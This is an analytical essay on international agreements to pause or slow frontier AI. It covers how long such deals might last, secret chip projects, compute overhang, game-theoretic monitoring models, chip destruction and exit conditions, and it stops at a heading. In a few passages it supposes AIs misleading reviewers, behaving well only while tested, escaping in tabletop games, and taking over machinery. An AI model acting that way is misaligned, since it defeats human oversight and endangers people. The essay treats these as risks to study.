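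The larger claims therefore depend on editing many genes at once, or on repeating the selection over several generations of cells in a laboratory, and neither method is ready for human use. The claims also assume that the effects of genes keep adding up far beyond the range seen in living people, which the advocate names as the main uncertainty. Even a large rise in test scores might not bring the sound judgement that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

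The embryo route would also take about two decades for the children to grow up, on top of the time needed to develop the method and solve alignment. If a reliable method existed in 2030, the first children would turn 20 around 2051. A few might do important research in their teens, but most scientists take longer to train. One researcher in the field thinks embryo engineering is quite likely to work within the next couple of decades. If the method took ten years, growing up took twenty and the research took another five to ten, N would be 35 to 40 years, and an agreement would have to outlast most of the governments and officials that signed it.

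Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but it looks considerably harder. The same researcher now thinks his earlier proposal for it was much too optimistic, and says it would need big breakthroughs in both editing genes and delivering the edits. Another participant suggested that brain implants might add three to four standard deviations. A Plan A author replied that he did not expect this, and would probably have written a different scenario if he did.

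A more speculative possibility is to copy human brains into software that can run at AI speed. One very low-confidence guess is that this could take three to five years with powerful AI and a budget of perhaps trillions of dollars. But AIs would do much of the work, so people would first need at least good control of them.

### What would settle it

The dispute over AI-assisted research depends on whether AI can reach correct conclusions where people cannot easily check them. Researchers could test this with questions whose answers they know but the AI does not. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving an AI the early notes, code and meeting records from research projects that finished after its training data ends, then comparing how it continues the work with what the human researchers did. In a second test, non-experts would use AI to work on problems that only experts can judge, and experts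 would mark the results. In a third, one team would have an AI hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team, using its own AI, would try to find them.

The test should include open-ended alignment questions as well as ones whose answers are easy to score, and each team should report how confident it is. If teams using AI were right at least as often as experts working alone, took a small fraction of the time and recognized when they might be wrong, Kokotajlo's estimate of a few years would become much more credible. If they repeatedly endorsed wrong conclusions with high confidence, even after careful review, that would support Soares's view, and a pause would have to be long enough for humans to do the difficult parts themselves.

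A good result would still leave some doubt, because the known answers would all concern systems weaker than superintelligence. It also wouldn't show whether the AIs behave well only while they think they are being tested. A bad result would be easier to interpret, since an AI that misleads its reviewers about finished projects is unlikely to be more reliable on unsolved problems. Researchers could run all three tests on existing systems without waiting for a pause.

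## How long an agreement would hold

If the safety work takes ten years, the agreement has to last ten years too, and Plan A gives it only about an even chance of doing so. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the plan, puts the risk of the deal declining within the first five years at roughly 35–40%, with wide error bars. By decline he means that the agreement either dissolves or loses most of its effect, and he thinks these two outcomes contribute about equally to the risk. The project's own estimate of the risk over ten years is roughly 48%, according to Friedman's critical essay on the plan, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*.

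### From five years to thirty

Lifland's estimate covers five years, and MIRI wants governments to be ready for decades. To see what his number might imply for longer periods, take the middle of his range, 37.5%, and suppose the risk is the same every year. The chance that an agreement lasts t years is then

0.625^(t/5)

This corresponds to a failure risk of about 9% a year. Half of such agreements would fail within seven and a half years, and only 6% would last thirty. These figures are an illustration, not a forecast by Lifland.

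If the yearly risk stayed at 9%, the risk over ten years would be 61%, but the project's estimate is 48%. For its five-year and ten-year estimates both to be right, the yearly risk would have to fall to a little under 4% after the fifth year. If it stayed there, a quarter of agreements would last thirty years.

Not knowing the rate has a similar effect, even if agreements do not grow stronger with age. Suppose a deal is equally likely to be flimsy, with a 20% risk of decline each year, or sturdy, with a 2% risk. The risk over five years is 38%, which matches Lifland's estimate. But nearly all flimsy deals would fail within ten years, so a deal that has lasted that long is probably sturdy.

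| Assumption | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk every year | 62.5% | 39% | 6% |
| Risk falls after year five | 62.5% | 52% | 25% |
| Even chance of flimsy or sturdy | 62% | 46% | 27% |

Lifland's five-year estimate is therefore consistent with either a 6% or a 27% chance that an agreement lasts thirty years. If the safety work is equally likely to take 5, 10 or 30 years, as in the earlier example, the agreement has a 36% chance of outlasting the work in the first row and a 45–46% chance in the others.

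The kind of decline also matters, because an agreement that has lost some of its inspections may still slow most developers down. If only outright dissolution counted as failure, Lifland's figures would imply a risk of about 19% over five years. At a constant rate, 66% of agreements would last ten years and 29% would last thirty.

### Why the risk might fall or rise

The first years may be the most fragile, because inspectors will have immature equipment and governments will have little experience of trusting it. Plan A predicts that this will improve. In its scenario, by 2040 lie detectors and better ways of monitoring chips without exposing private data have made each side very confident that the other has no secret project. Officials and companies would also have built careers and businesses around the agreement, and would lose out if it collapsed.

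Friedman doubts that better monitoring would do much to keep countries in an agreement. Inspectors can establish whether a country is breaking a rule, but they cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as its leaders, technology and relative power change. Plan A gives Chinese companies time to catch up, which Washington may come to find intolerable. Beijing, however, would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are all part of the chip supply chain and would bargain for their own terms.

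Elections could also end an agreement. A deal signed in 2029 would have to outlast the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036 to reach 2040. Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours how this might go wrong. After several good years, a new president favours faster AI, and American companies say that recent alignment research has shown them a safe path to superintelligence. Other governments are not convinced, but they are not frightened enough to wreck both economies by retaliating, so the United States goes ahead. In this scenario, the agreement ends because the safety work has partly succeeded. Research results that look better than they are could shorten H while N is still uncertain.

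A conflict unrelated to AI, such as a war over Taiwan, could also end the agreement. That risk would not necessarily fall over time.

### What ended real agreements

Astral Codex Ten calls arms control the clearest precedent. The table lists three security agreements that have ended and two treaties that remain in force.

| Agreement | What it limits or limited | In force | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
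| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | American and Soviet missile defences | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew to build more defences |
| START I and New START | American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 1994–2009 and 2011–2026 | START I expired on schedule; Russia suspended New START in 2023, and it expired in 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Iran's nuclear programme, in return for relief from sanctions | From 2016 | The United States left in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 |
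| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The spread of nuclear weapons | Since 1970 | Still in force, though North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Montreal Protocol | Chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Since 1989 | Still in force, and countries have phased out nearly all the main chemicals |

Together these five agreements were in force for about 157 years, counting the Iran deal only until the American withdrawal. Three of them ended, which is a rate of about 2% a year, or about 5% counting only those three. Lifland's figure for dissolution alone works out to about 4% a year, which looks reasonable given this record. But five famous treaties are a tiny and unrepresentative sample, and none restrained a technology that its members expected to decide the balance of world power within a few years.

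None of the three ended because inspectors caught someone cheating. International inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits when the United States left the deal. Both American withdrawals came within a year and a half of a new president taking office. The new administration that left the ABM Treaty thought it no longer suited the threats the country faced. This supports Friedman's view that verification is not enough to hold an agreement together. A violation does not necessarily end an agreement, either. The ABM Treaty continued for more than a decade after American intelligence discovered a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated it.

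New START is a good example of gradual decline. Inspectors stopped visiting nuclear bases in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never returned. Russia suspended its participation three years later, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits on weapon numbers. The treaty lasted fifteen years if only its formal end counts, or nine if inspections are considered essential.

The two treaties still in force had advantages that an AI agreement might lack. Under the Montreal Protocol, chemical companies could sell substitutes, richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. When factories in eastern China began making a banned chemical again, around 2013, scientists noticed it in air samples, but a hidden AI project would leave no such trace. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers its members help with civilian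 nuclear power and lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agreement would have to restrain the strongest countries most.

Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side could reverse, all backed by domestic laws that could outlast a change of leader. This might produce a sturdier agreement, but building it would take time. If superintelligence is a few years away, governments might complete the modest first steps but never reach the important ones.

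### Secret projects

An agreement can also fail while every government still claims to support it. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspections, whereas Plan A would have extensive ones. A large AI project would also be harder to hide, because it needs a great deal of electricity and specialised hardware. But Plan A still assumes that some chips would escape detection.

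Alexander puts the missing share of chips at 1.5%. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide to the scenario, reports that in the main text each side is confident the other is hiding no more than about 1%. Inspectors lose track of chips mainly because smugglers kept no record of their customers, or because the owners had already scrapped the chips. Satellite images later show data centres containing half of the missing 1%, and both governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who reports the rest.

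The project modelled a case in which the Chinese government smuggles chips to a site beneath a hydroelectric power station. The site has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of around 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. One reply in the discussion of thezvi's post says a secret effort would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. It would also struggle to use the expert-level AIs that are legal for its research, because monitors would check what customers asked those AIs to do. These limits explain the project's estimate of more than a decade.

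One reader was baffled that the secret project would take more than ten years to reach superintelligence. Without the deal, the scenario's leading companies would have been about a year away from it, and open research would give the secret project most of their discoveries.

How long an agreement would hold depends on how strongly research speed depends on compute. If speed is proportional to compute, a project with a thirtieth of the compute takes thirty years to do one year's work. If speed rises only with the square root of compute, it takes about five and a half years. An estimate above ten years is therefore plausible, but only if speed depends fairly strongly on compute. The amount of hidden hardware matters just as much. The missing 1.5% would come to 3 million chips, six times as many as in the modelled case. If one government somehow gathered them all, the gap would shrink from thirtyfold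 to fivefold, and one year's work would take five years even if speed were proportional to compute.

Kokotajlo has a good reply to people who expect secret projects to move much faster. If a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the giant open projects could do so in a few months, and the present race would be even more dangerous than he thinks. That is a reason to want an agreement, but it doesn't show that the agreement would hold.

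The reply on thezvi's post puts the chance that a secret project reaches expert level undetected before 2040 at around 10%, and the chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades by then at about 50%. On these figures, the greater danger over ten years is that governments openly abandon or weaken the deal. That could change over thirty years. One reader calculates that the secret project in the scenario would reach expert level around 2043, and Kokotajlo agrees that such a project could do "all sorts of things" over several decades. A long halt would require keeping chips away from secret projects at the outset and finding any that start anyway.

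Governments might be strongly tempted to cheat. In three or four of the project's hundred or so tabletop exercises, the United States or China, or both, ran a secret AI project while taking part in an international shutdown. The shutdown in those games was a response to an AI's escape. The players ran out of time before learning who would win.

### More efficient algorithms

If the computation needed for a dangerous AI keeps falling about threefold a year, as in the estimate MIRI cites, a cluster too small for inspectors to find will eventually be enough. A rough formula for the time until then is

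years left = ln(C / c) / ln(g)

Here C is the computation a dangerous AI would need with today's methods, c is the computation a hidden cluster can perform in a year, and g is the factor by which algorithms improve each year.

A cluster of 100 H100s, roughly the size MIRI thinks inspectors would struggle to find, could perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous AI would take 10²⁸ operations today.

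| Speed of algorithmic progress | Years until 100 chips are enough |
|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 7 |
| Half that speed | 15 |
| A tenth of that speed | 73 |

On these assumptions, slowing research extends the agreement much more than improving the search for chips. If inspectors learned to find clusters half as large, the agreement would last less than eight months longer at the historical rate of progress. Halving the speed of research would add more than seven years.

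The historical rate may overstate the danger from small clusters. A participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, a group with a hundred chips would benefit from only a small part of that progress and would be closer to the last row of the table. One of the scenario's defenders also points out that people have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without finding one that works with little compute. This is reasonable evidence that such a design is hard to find, but humans did nearly all of that searching, and AIs that are good at research could search much faster.

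Plan S would ban research into better algorithms. Hamamoto reports that in the project's sketch, AI research becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, and progress becomes at least ten times slower. Plan A relies on weaker measures, chiefly its preference for larger training runs and its open research. Alexander thinks governments could slow algorithmic progress cheaply, but that stopping it might require authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown.

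One critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion thinks Plan A's approach is badly inadequate, because publishing everything would also publish the discovery that made chip limits useless. This critic would allow only researchers with security clearances to see advanced work, make sharing it a serious crime, and station Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. The US government has restricted publication on military radar and nuclear weapons for decades, so such rules are at least possible.

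Another participant asked what would happen once those officials learned of an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence. Both governments would know the method, and either could use it in secret. The critic conceded that this would still be very bad and that the main benefit of secrecy is delay. Kokotajlo was open to tighter restrictions if governments had the will to impose them, but worried that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI was safe. So secrecy would mainly keep the method from companies, criminals and smaller countries. The agreement between the two largest powers would then depend on each believing that the technology would destroy it too.

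### Whether a halt or a slowdown would last longer

Plan A predicts that a halt would be the less stable of the two. According to a passage quoted in *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, Plan S could well break down into another race after about ten years, even if governments carried it out competently. Lifland guesses that better AI would help countries develop technologies that stabilise a deal, such as improved verification, but he is not confident because AI progress could also be destabilising.

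He also favors a slowdown because it would accomplish more than a halt if the agreement failed. Three years of Plan A would give researchers three years of help from improving AIs, while a three-year halt would gain the same time but produce much less useful work. If he thought the risk of decline was very low, he would consider the two plans close in value and might prefer Plan S, though he would still want to proceed to superintelligence within roughly 30 to 100 years.

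Critics in the same discussion reply that a halt is easier to maintain because it has a single rule. Under a slowdown, they argue, companies would keep their staff, momentum and interest in getting the next approval. One critic wants several years without any new frontier training, so that people come to see such training as dangerous and exceptional. Another argues that once countries have passed the obvious stopping point, they will find it harder to agree on a new one.

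The critics also question whether stabilising a deal requires better AI. One cites Community Notes, which lets users of a social network add corrections to misleading posts and did not need language models. Governments could likewise improve inspections, public debate and dispute procedures during a halt. This weakens Lifland's argument, although some verification problems may well be easier to solve with more capable AI.

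The treaty record does not clearly favour either side. The ABM Treaty set fairly simple limits and lasted thirty years. The Montreal Protocol has lasted longer while its members repeatedly revised the rules, but they were mostly tightening limits on chemicals they wanted to abandon. Under a slowdown, governments would repeatedly loosen limits on something they wanted more of. Critics also point to human cloning, where a strong taboo has held, but cloning a person offers a country no military advantage.

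Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that nobody really knows which kind of agreement will be politically feasible. He thinks people in Washington understand what is possible now but are poor judges of what will be possible after AI has changed the world for a few more years. He currently guesses that Plan A would be more feasible and more stable.

A halt may need to be much more stable than a slowdown to have the same chance of lasting long enough. Suppose safety work takes ten years under a slowdown, because researchers can use better AI, and thirty years under a halt. If the slowdown has a 9% risk of collapsing each year, it has a 39% chance of lasting until the work is done. The halt has the same chance only if its yearly risk is about 3%. If better AI did not shorten the work, the halt would only need to be as stable as the slowdown, and the critics' simpler rule might make the halt the better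 choice.

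## How growth in computing power limits a pause

A pause stops AI from becoming more capable, but it doesn't necessarily stop companies from making chips. If chips pile up for years and the agreement then fails, the AI race resumes at a faster pace than before the pause. Researchers call this a compute overhang. The overhang could also make the agreement more likely to fail, because countries would have less time to react if one of them cheated.

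### A faster race after the pause

In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, published by the research nonprofit Forethought, Tom Davidson compares Plan A to a city that keeps a fire outside its gates while filling its streets with dry wood. Under the plan, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about a hundredfold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033 and nobody destroyed the new chips, an explosion that would have taken a year with 2030's compute might take two weeks. By 2040, it might take less than a day.

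Kokotajlo made a milder claim to 80,000 Hours. He said a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033.

Davidson's figures assume that more compute speeds up all the research. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on the forum LessWrong objected that extra chips will not speed up an experiment that takes a week to give a result. The table shows how much such assumptions matter for an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal.

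| Assumption | Deal fails in 2033 | Deal fails in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute makes research five times as fast | 15 days | 14 hours |
| Research speed rises with the square root of compute | 37 days | 4 days |
| As in the first row, but compute cannot speed up a tenth of the work | 50 days | 37 days |

The one-tenth share is invented, but even a small amount of slow work keeps the explosion from finishing within hours. A race lasting five to seven weeks would still leave very little time for diplomacy or for checking whether each new AI was safe.

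Researchers might also be better prepared by then. A reply under *Plan A by AI 2040* argues that the risk depends on how much people know about alignment when the explosion begins, and that they would keep learning during the slowdown. Davidson thinks the harm from extra speed depends on how dangerous the explosion would have been anyway. If it was 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster could hardly raise the risk. If a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the extra chips could raise the risk a lot.

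Algorithms would accumulate too. Under Plan A, companies publish their new algorithms, including those that regulators consider too dangerous to use, so a country that left the deal could start using all the forbidden ones at once. One reader in the AI Futures Project's online discussion pointed out that an unexpected breakthrough in algorithms would have a much larger effect in a world full of chips than in one that had restricted them.

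### Whether safety research can keep ahead

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, put growing compute and growing safety knowledge into one model. It covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and top-expert-level AI. At any moment, the risk of catastrophe per month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best AI, on a scale from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second, and dF/dt is how fast it is rising. The term h(F) is the danger of using a system that capable. The next term is the danger of moving to a stronger model, since nobody yet knows how it will behave, and k(F) is the risk per unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both dangers at every later level of capability.

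A pause immediately removes the danger that comes from advancing. The danger from existing systems remains, but it falls as S grows. If developers spend 5% of their compute on safety, a year of research adds about 1.03 to S and multiplies all later danger by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. A second year at that rate would lower the combined multiplier to about 0.13.

The 0.36 is based on two judgements rather than measurements. In a worked example, the AI Futures Project judged that development at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe and that a strict safety regime would reduce this to about 40%. Gan fitted the model to give a 75% risk for full-speed development and 40% for a twelve-month pause with no growth in compute. The model therefore provides no evidence for either figure. If the target had been 60% instead of 40%, the same method would have given a factor of about 0.64, and safety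 research would look much less powerful.

With those inputs, Gan calculates the risk when two countries race or pause together. One of them starts six months behind the other.

| Length of joint pause | Risk of global catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 80% |
| 12 months | 27% |
| 24 months | 7% |
| 36 months | 2.3% |
| 48 months | 1.5% |

Compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so the longer the pause, the faster AI development moves once it restarts. A longer pause still lowers the risk because safety knowledge grows quickly enough to outweigh the extra speed. In this model, the buildup of compute is no reason to avoid a pause that both sides keep to.

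These low risks also depend on the assumption that the first country to reach top-expert level ends the danger from the other country's AI. If both programmes run to completion, a 24-month pause leaves a risk of 79% rather than 7%. In the model, the country that is behind does less safety research, and a pause does not help it enough to keep the risk low.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

The overhang does more damage to the agreement itself. If both countries have paused and the follower, which is six months behind, secretly resumes, it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stayed paused. About 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from copying the leader, but there is less to copy as the gap closes, so its later progress depends on its own research, which is slow.

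Those 12 months are the leader's response window, the time it has to discover the cheating and act. Compute keeps growing during the pause, but the capability gap stays the same. After two years the follower has 16 times as much compute, which in Gan's model makes its own research four times as fast. It could then catch up in 5.74 months.

Gan next works out whether both countries would keep the agreement. In arbitrary units, each country gets 3.2 if it cheats and the other finds out too late, 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Without monitoring, each does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer a pause.

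Monitoring changes this by making discovery more likely. Let m be the average number of discoveries a month that inspectors would make if a secret project existed, and w the response window in months. The chance of discovering the project in time is 1 − e^(−mw). After a timely discovery, the other country restarts its own programme and both are back in the race, worth 1.0 each. Cheating is then no better than complying if

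m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w

so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Complying instead of racing raises it by 1.5 (2.5 − 1.0), so a country will accept monitoring only if m is at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. Countries will therefore accept enough monitoring only while the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

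| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Will both pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and cooperation fails after that, even though neither country has cheated and the leader is as far ahead as it was on the first day. More inspections could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

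The monitoring in this example is light. At the start, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a secret project, and would have only a 32% chance of doing so in time. That is just enough to deter a government that weighs the odds exactly as Gan does. A government that cheated anyway would get away with it about two times in three. To cut that to one time in ten, the countries would need six times as much monitoring from the first day, which would cost each of them about 5.2, more than three times the most they would pay. Real governments would probably want much better odds of catching a cheater, so they might never sign on these terms.

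### What moves the date

| Change to the main example | Month when cooperation fails |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Restarting takes two months after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
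| The follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Cannot start |

In the half-price case, the limit falls at month 31.8 because Gan sets the length of the pause at 36 months. A cheater who started after month 31.8 could not catch up before the pause ended.

Matched safety research works by making the agreement more valuable. In the simulation, it lowers the risk that remains after a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the risk in the game raises the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.6, so each country is willing to pay more for monitoring and has less to gain by cheating. The countries can then manage with a window of 5.44 months. Gan finds that the benefit remains unless the extra inspections raise the total cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

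Equal compute matters for Plan A, which would deliberately bring China closer to the United States. The project expects the United States to have 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%. In Gan's model, an agreement cannot start if the follower has even half the leader's compute and relies entirely on its own research, because it could close a six-month gap in six months. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough, and an agreement could start even between countries with equal compute.

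If neither country is ahead, a cheater takes the lead immediately, so Gan has to assume how large a lead would be decisive. Cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive lead is 12 months of full-speed progress, but never starts if six months is enough.

Plan A's five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months that the agreement lasts in Gan's main example. But compute grows fourfold a year in Gan's model, whereas the project expects it to grow only 1.3-fold to twofold a year from 2034. Refitting Gan's equations to a doubling every year extends the agreement to about 35 months. A doubling every 18 months, around the middle of the project's range, extends it to about 50 months, and towards the slow end of the range it would outlast the five years. The number of new chips that governments allow during the pause may therefore matter as much as the quality of their inspections.

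### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the game's values for illustration, and says no evidence shows how much a country values its survival or its control over the future. The game also assumes milder dangers than the simulation. Governments in the game expect a race to end in catastrophe 40% of the time, compared with 80% in the simulation.

If a race is 80% likely to end in disaster, a country that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join it. Its threat to restart is therefore not believable, and no amount of monitoring deters the cheater. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

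Gan also tried a 25% risk from full-speed development instead of 75%. The threat to restart then works from the first day, but the countries gain so little by avoiding a race that cooperation fails almost immediately.

Another assumption is that a country that pauses loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes the level at which it paused. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes a leader that waits for the full 36 months. But the leader still reaches top-expert level first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. If the strategic advantage depends on reaching that level first, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating.

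The game covers one round of decisions, with no false alarms and no chance to renegotiate. False alarms would make an agreement harder to keep, while the prospect of future dealings might make it easier. These simplifications make the exact dates unreliable. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable, because it requires only that a secret project can work faster with more chips. The window shrank in every variation that gave the countries any time to respond.

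### Destroying the new chips

The AI Futures Project proposes making the overhang reversible. If the deal collapsed, each country could destroy the data centres the other had built since signing, which would return the world to roughly the compute it had before. The project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had earlier proposed a related deterrent, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate the world through AI. Under Plan A, the two countries would agree to make themselves easy to sabotage.

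Kokotajlo describes two ways to do this and would use both. New chips could require a regular code from the rival country and stop working without it. Each country could also put its new data centres on foreign soil, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's homeland. He expects the staff would wreck the chips rather than let an enemy have them. A critic quoted by thezvi cannot imagine Canadian voters allowing China to build thousands of data centres in their country. Kokotajlo replies that some other country would probably volunteer in return for money or influence over AI.

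Davidson doubts that the threat would work. If an explosion took two weeks, a country would have to detect it within days, while the cheater used millions of expert-level AIs to search for holes in the monitoring. It would then have to destroy the data centres before the cheater could copy its new AI to another site or send troops to defend them. A third major power would make this harder still, because the United States might have to rely on China to destroy Europe's data centres, and China and Europe could cheat together.

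His greatest concern is that the victim would choose not to act, because a country that destroyed the cheater's data centres would lose its own in retaliation. Fear of retaliation would therefore discourage the punishment, whereas under nuclear deterrence it discourages the attack. The victim would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and robots to prevent a quick recovery, and by then these might make up most of the physical economy.

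China would have a further reason to hesitate. Both countries would keep their pre-deal chips in protected storage, and the United States would have ten times as many. Destroying all other chips would cut China's compute from more than half of America's to a tenth.

Kokotajlo answers that destroying data centres is meant to be costly, so that nobody would do it over a tariff. He expects outsiders to notice a dangerous project very quickly because research logs would be public. He concedes that a country might call the others' bluff and go ahead. But he argues that the others would allow this only if they thought the danger was fairly low. By then, he adds, the world would have had several more years to prepare than it will on its present course.

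That is a fair comparison with a race today, but it relies on governments judging the danger correctly within a few days. If they wrongly decided the project was safe, the extra chips would leave them less time to discover the mistake than if there had never been a deal.

Threatening to destroy compute has an advantage over the threat in Gan's model, where a country can respond to cheating only by joining the race. Joining the race is a poor threat when a race would probably kill everyone, whereas destroying the cheater's chips makes more sense the more dangerous the race looks. The threat to destroy chips would be weakest if governments had come to see superintelligence as fairly safe, because they would then have little reason to wreck their economies to stop it.

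Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb data centres automatically when they detected a violation. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy before anyone checked whether the violation was real.

### Banning new data centres

Davidson would prefer to begin with the opposite approach, in which governments ban new data centres and chip factories but let capability rise slowly through better algorithms. If the agreement failed, countries would need time to build more compute, so the race could not speed up as suddenly. This approach resembles the variant of Plan A that a Lightcone staff member favours, which relies mainly on limiting compute.

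Davidson admits that fixing the supply of chips has two serious drawbacks. Developers would be under pressure to use smaller, more efficient models whose reasoning people cannot read, whereas more chips would let them build huge models that reason in readable text. Algorithms are also much easier to steal than data centres, so a secret project would benefit from progress in them. Davidson would reduce the leaks with better security, and by favouring algorithms that work only on very large clusters or run badly on other people's chips.

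Kokotajlo called this a "very reasonable alternative" that he would be very happy with, but he preferred Plan A for several reasons. A country can destroy a data centre but can't "uninvent" an algorithm. Davidson's approach would also rely on new designs, which Kokotajlo considers riskier than larger training runs. Extra compute would make safer but less efficient methods more practical. Under Plan A, companies might make up for a tenfold loss of efficiency within a year or two, but with a fixed supply of compute they would have to work ten times more slowly. The economy would also grow less without new data centres.

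Davidson's best argument is that governments could change their minds later if they allowed better algorithms first. If the algorithms turned out to be too dangerous, governments could allow more data centres instead. But if they allowed more data centres first and then found that they could not reliably destroy them, they would struggle to persuade anyone to give up such valuable property.

This is a reason to add chips slowly, but switching would not return governments to where they began. They would have both more compute and the new algorithms, which together could make a later collapse worse. However, Kokotajlo's point about uninventing algorithms also applies to Plan A, since companies would still discover and publish algorithms they were not allowed to use.

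A ban on new chips would slow the shrinking of the response window in Gan's model, but would not necessarily stop it. The model has no separate term for better algorithms. If these sped up a secret project's own research, the window would shrink even with the same number of chips.

### Dismantling chip production

The most drastic proposed remedy is to dismantle the chip industry and destroy many existing chips, which would remove the overhang instead of managing it. It would also disperse the teams who know how to build the machines that chip factories need. The participant who proposed this in the online discussion of Plan A trusts governments to control physical objects such as chip factories far more than to supervise algorithms.

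Chips also wear out. The same participant thinks most fail after about five years of use, so a secret project that could not buy replacements would gradually lose its compute. Any AI the project built would have trouble turning its intelligence into power in a world with few robots or data centres. The AI would first have to build factories, which other countries could see and bomb. Under Plan A, a secretly built AI could instead try to take over existing machinery.

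Better algorithms could cancel out the loss of chips. Suppose a hidden project's stock of chips shrinks by a fifth each year. At the historical rate, algorithms make each remaining chip about three times as useful every year, so the project's effective compute still grows about 2.4-fold a year. It shrinks only if algorithmic progress slows to less than about a fifth of its historical pace. Governments that dismantle the chip industry would therefore need to limit research too, unless progress slows on its own because researchers have fewer chips for experiments.

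Supporters expect both the United States and China to be too frightened of AI to run a secret project, and think spies would probably discover one. Another participant replied that fear might make the two countries agree on a lower limit, but that each could still gain an advantage by secretly exceeding it. One of Plan A's authors worried about a slower failure, in which talks on restarting development drag on into the 2040s while a secret project gets closer to automating AI research.

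Governments unwilling to destroy the chip industry could stop it from expanding. The AI Futures Project's sketch of Plan S allows chip factories to grow slowly under regulation while AI capability stays frozen. One critic called this a mistake because the race would begin with more compute when the halt ended. MIRI's draft would let its council cap chip production, which seems the better rule for a long halt. If factories only replaced worn-out chips, existing AI could keep running, and a country that broke the agreement would at least have to build any extra compute afterward.

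## What counts as a credible exit plan

An agreement to limit AI can end because a member withdraws, or because the members decide it has achieved its purpose. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that negotiators should design the agreement to make the second ending more likely. They have little guidance, because most proposals focus on the restrictions and give much less detail about how to lift them.

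Before signing, governments will probably want to know what would end the pause. They would be giving up economic growth and possibly a military advantage, and voters and companies would ask how long it would last. Without agreed conditions for ending the pause, the restart would depend on which leaders were in office and how impatient they were, and alignment researchers would not know what they had to show.

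An exit plan needs a technical route to safe superintelligence, a test of whether researchers have completed it, and a body that decides whether they have passed. The moratorium on commercial whaling shows that the deciding body can fail to agree even after scientists have done their part. The International Whaling Commission voted for the moratorium in 1982 and promised a review by 1990. Its scientists then developed a method for setting safe catch limits, which the commission endorsed in 1994. But lifting the moratorium takes three-quarters of the votes, many members had come to oppose whaling on any terms, and the two sides never agreed on inspections. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

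Finke assumes an agreement that caps the compute used to train an AI and raises the cap in steps. Meeting a relaxation condition loosens the limits, while meeting a termination condition ends the agreement. A high enough cap would amount to termination.

As Finke notes, a fixed cap on training compute would also become less restrictive as algorithms and data improved. If algorithms continued to become three times as efficient each year, a training run at the cap after five years would match one that used about 243 times as much compute on the first day.

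### How treaties plan for their own end

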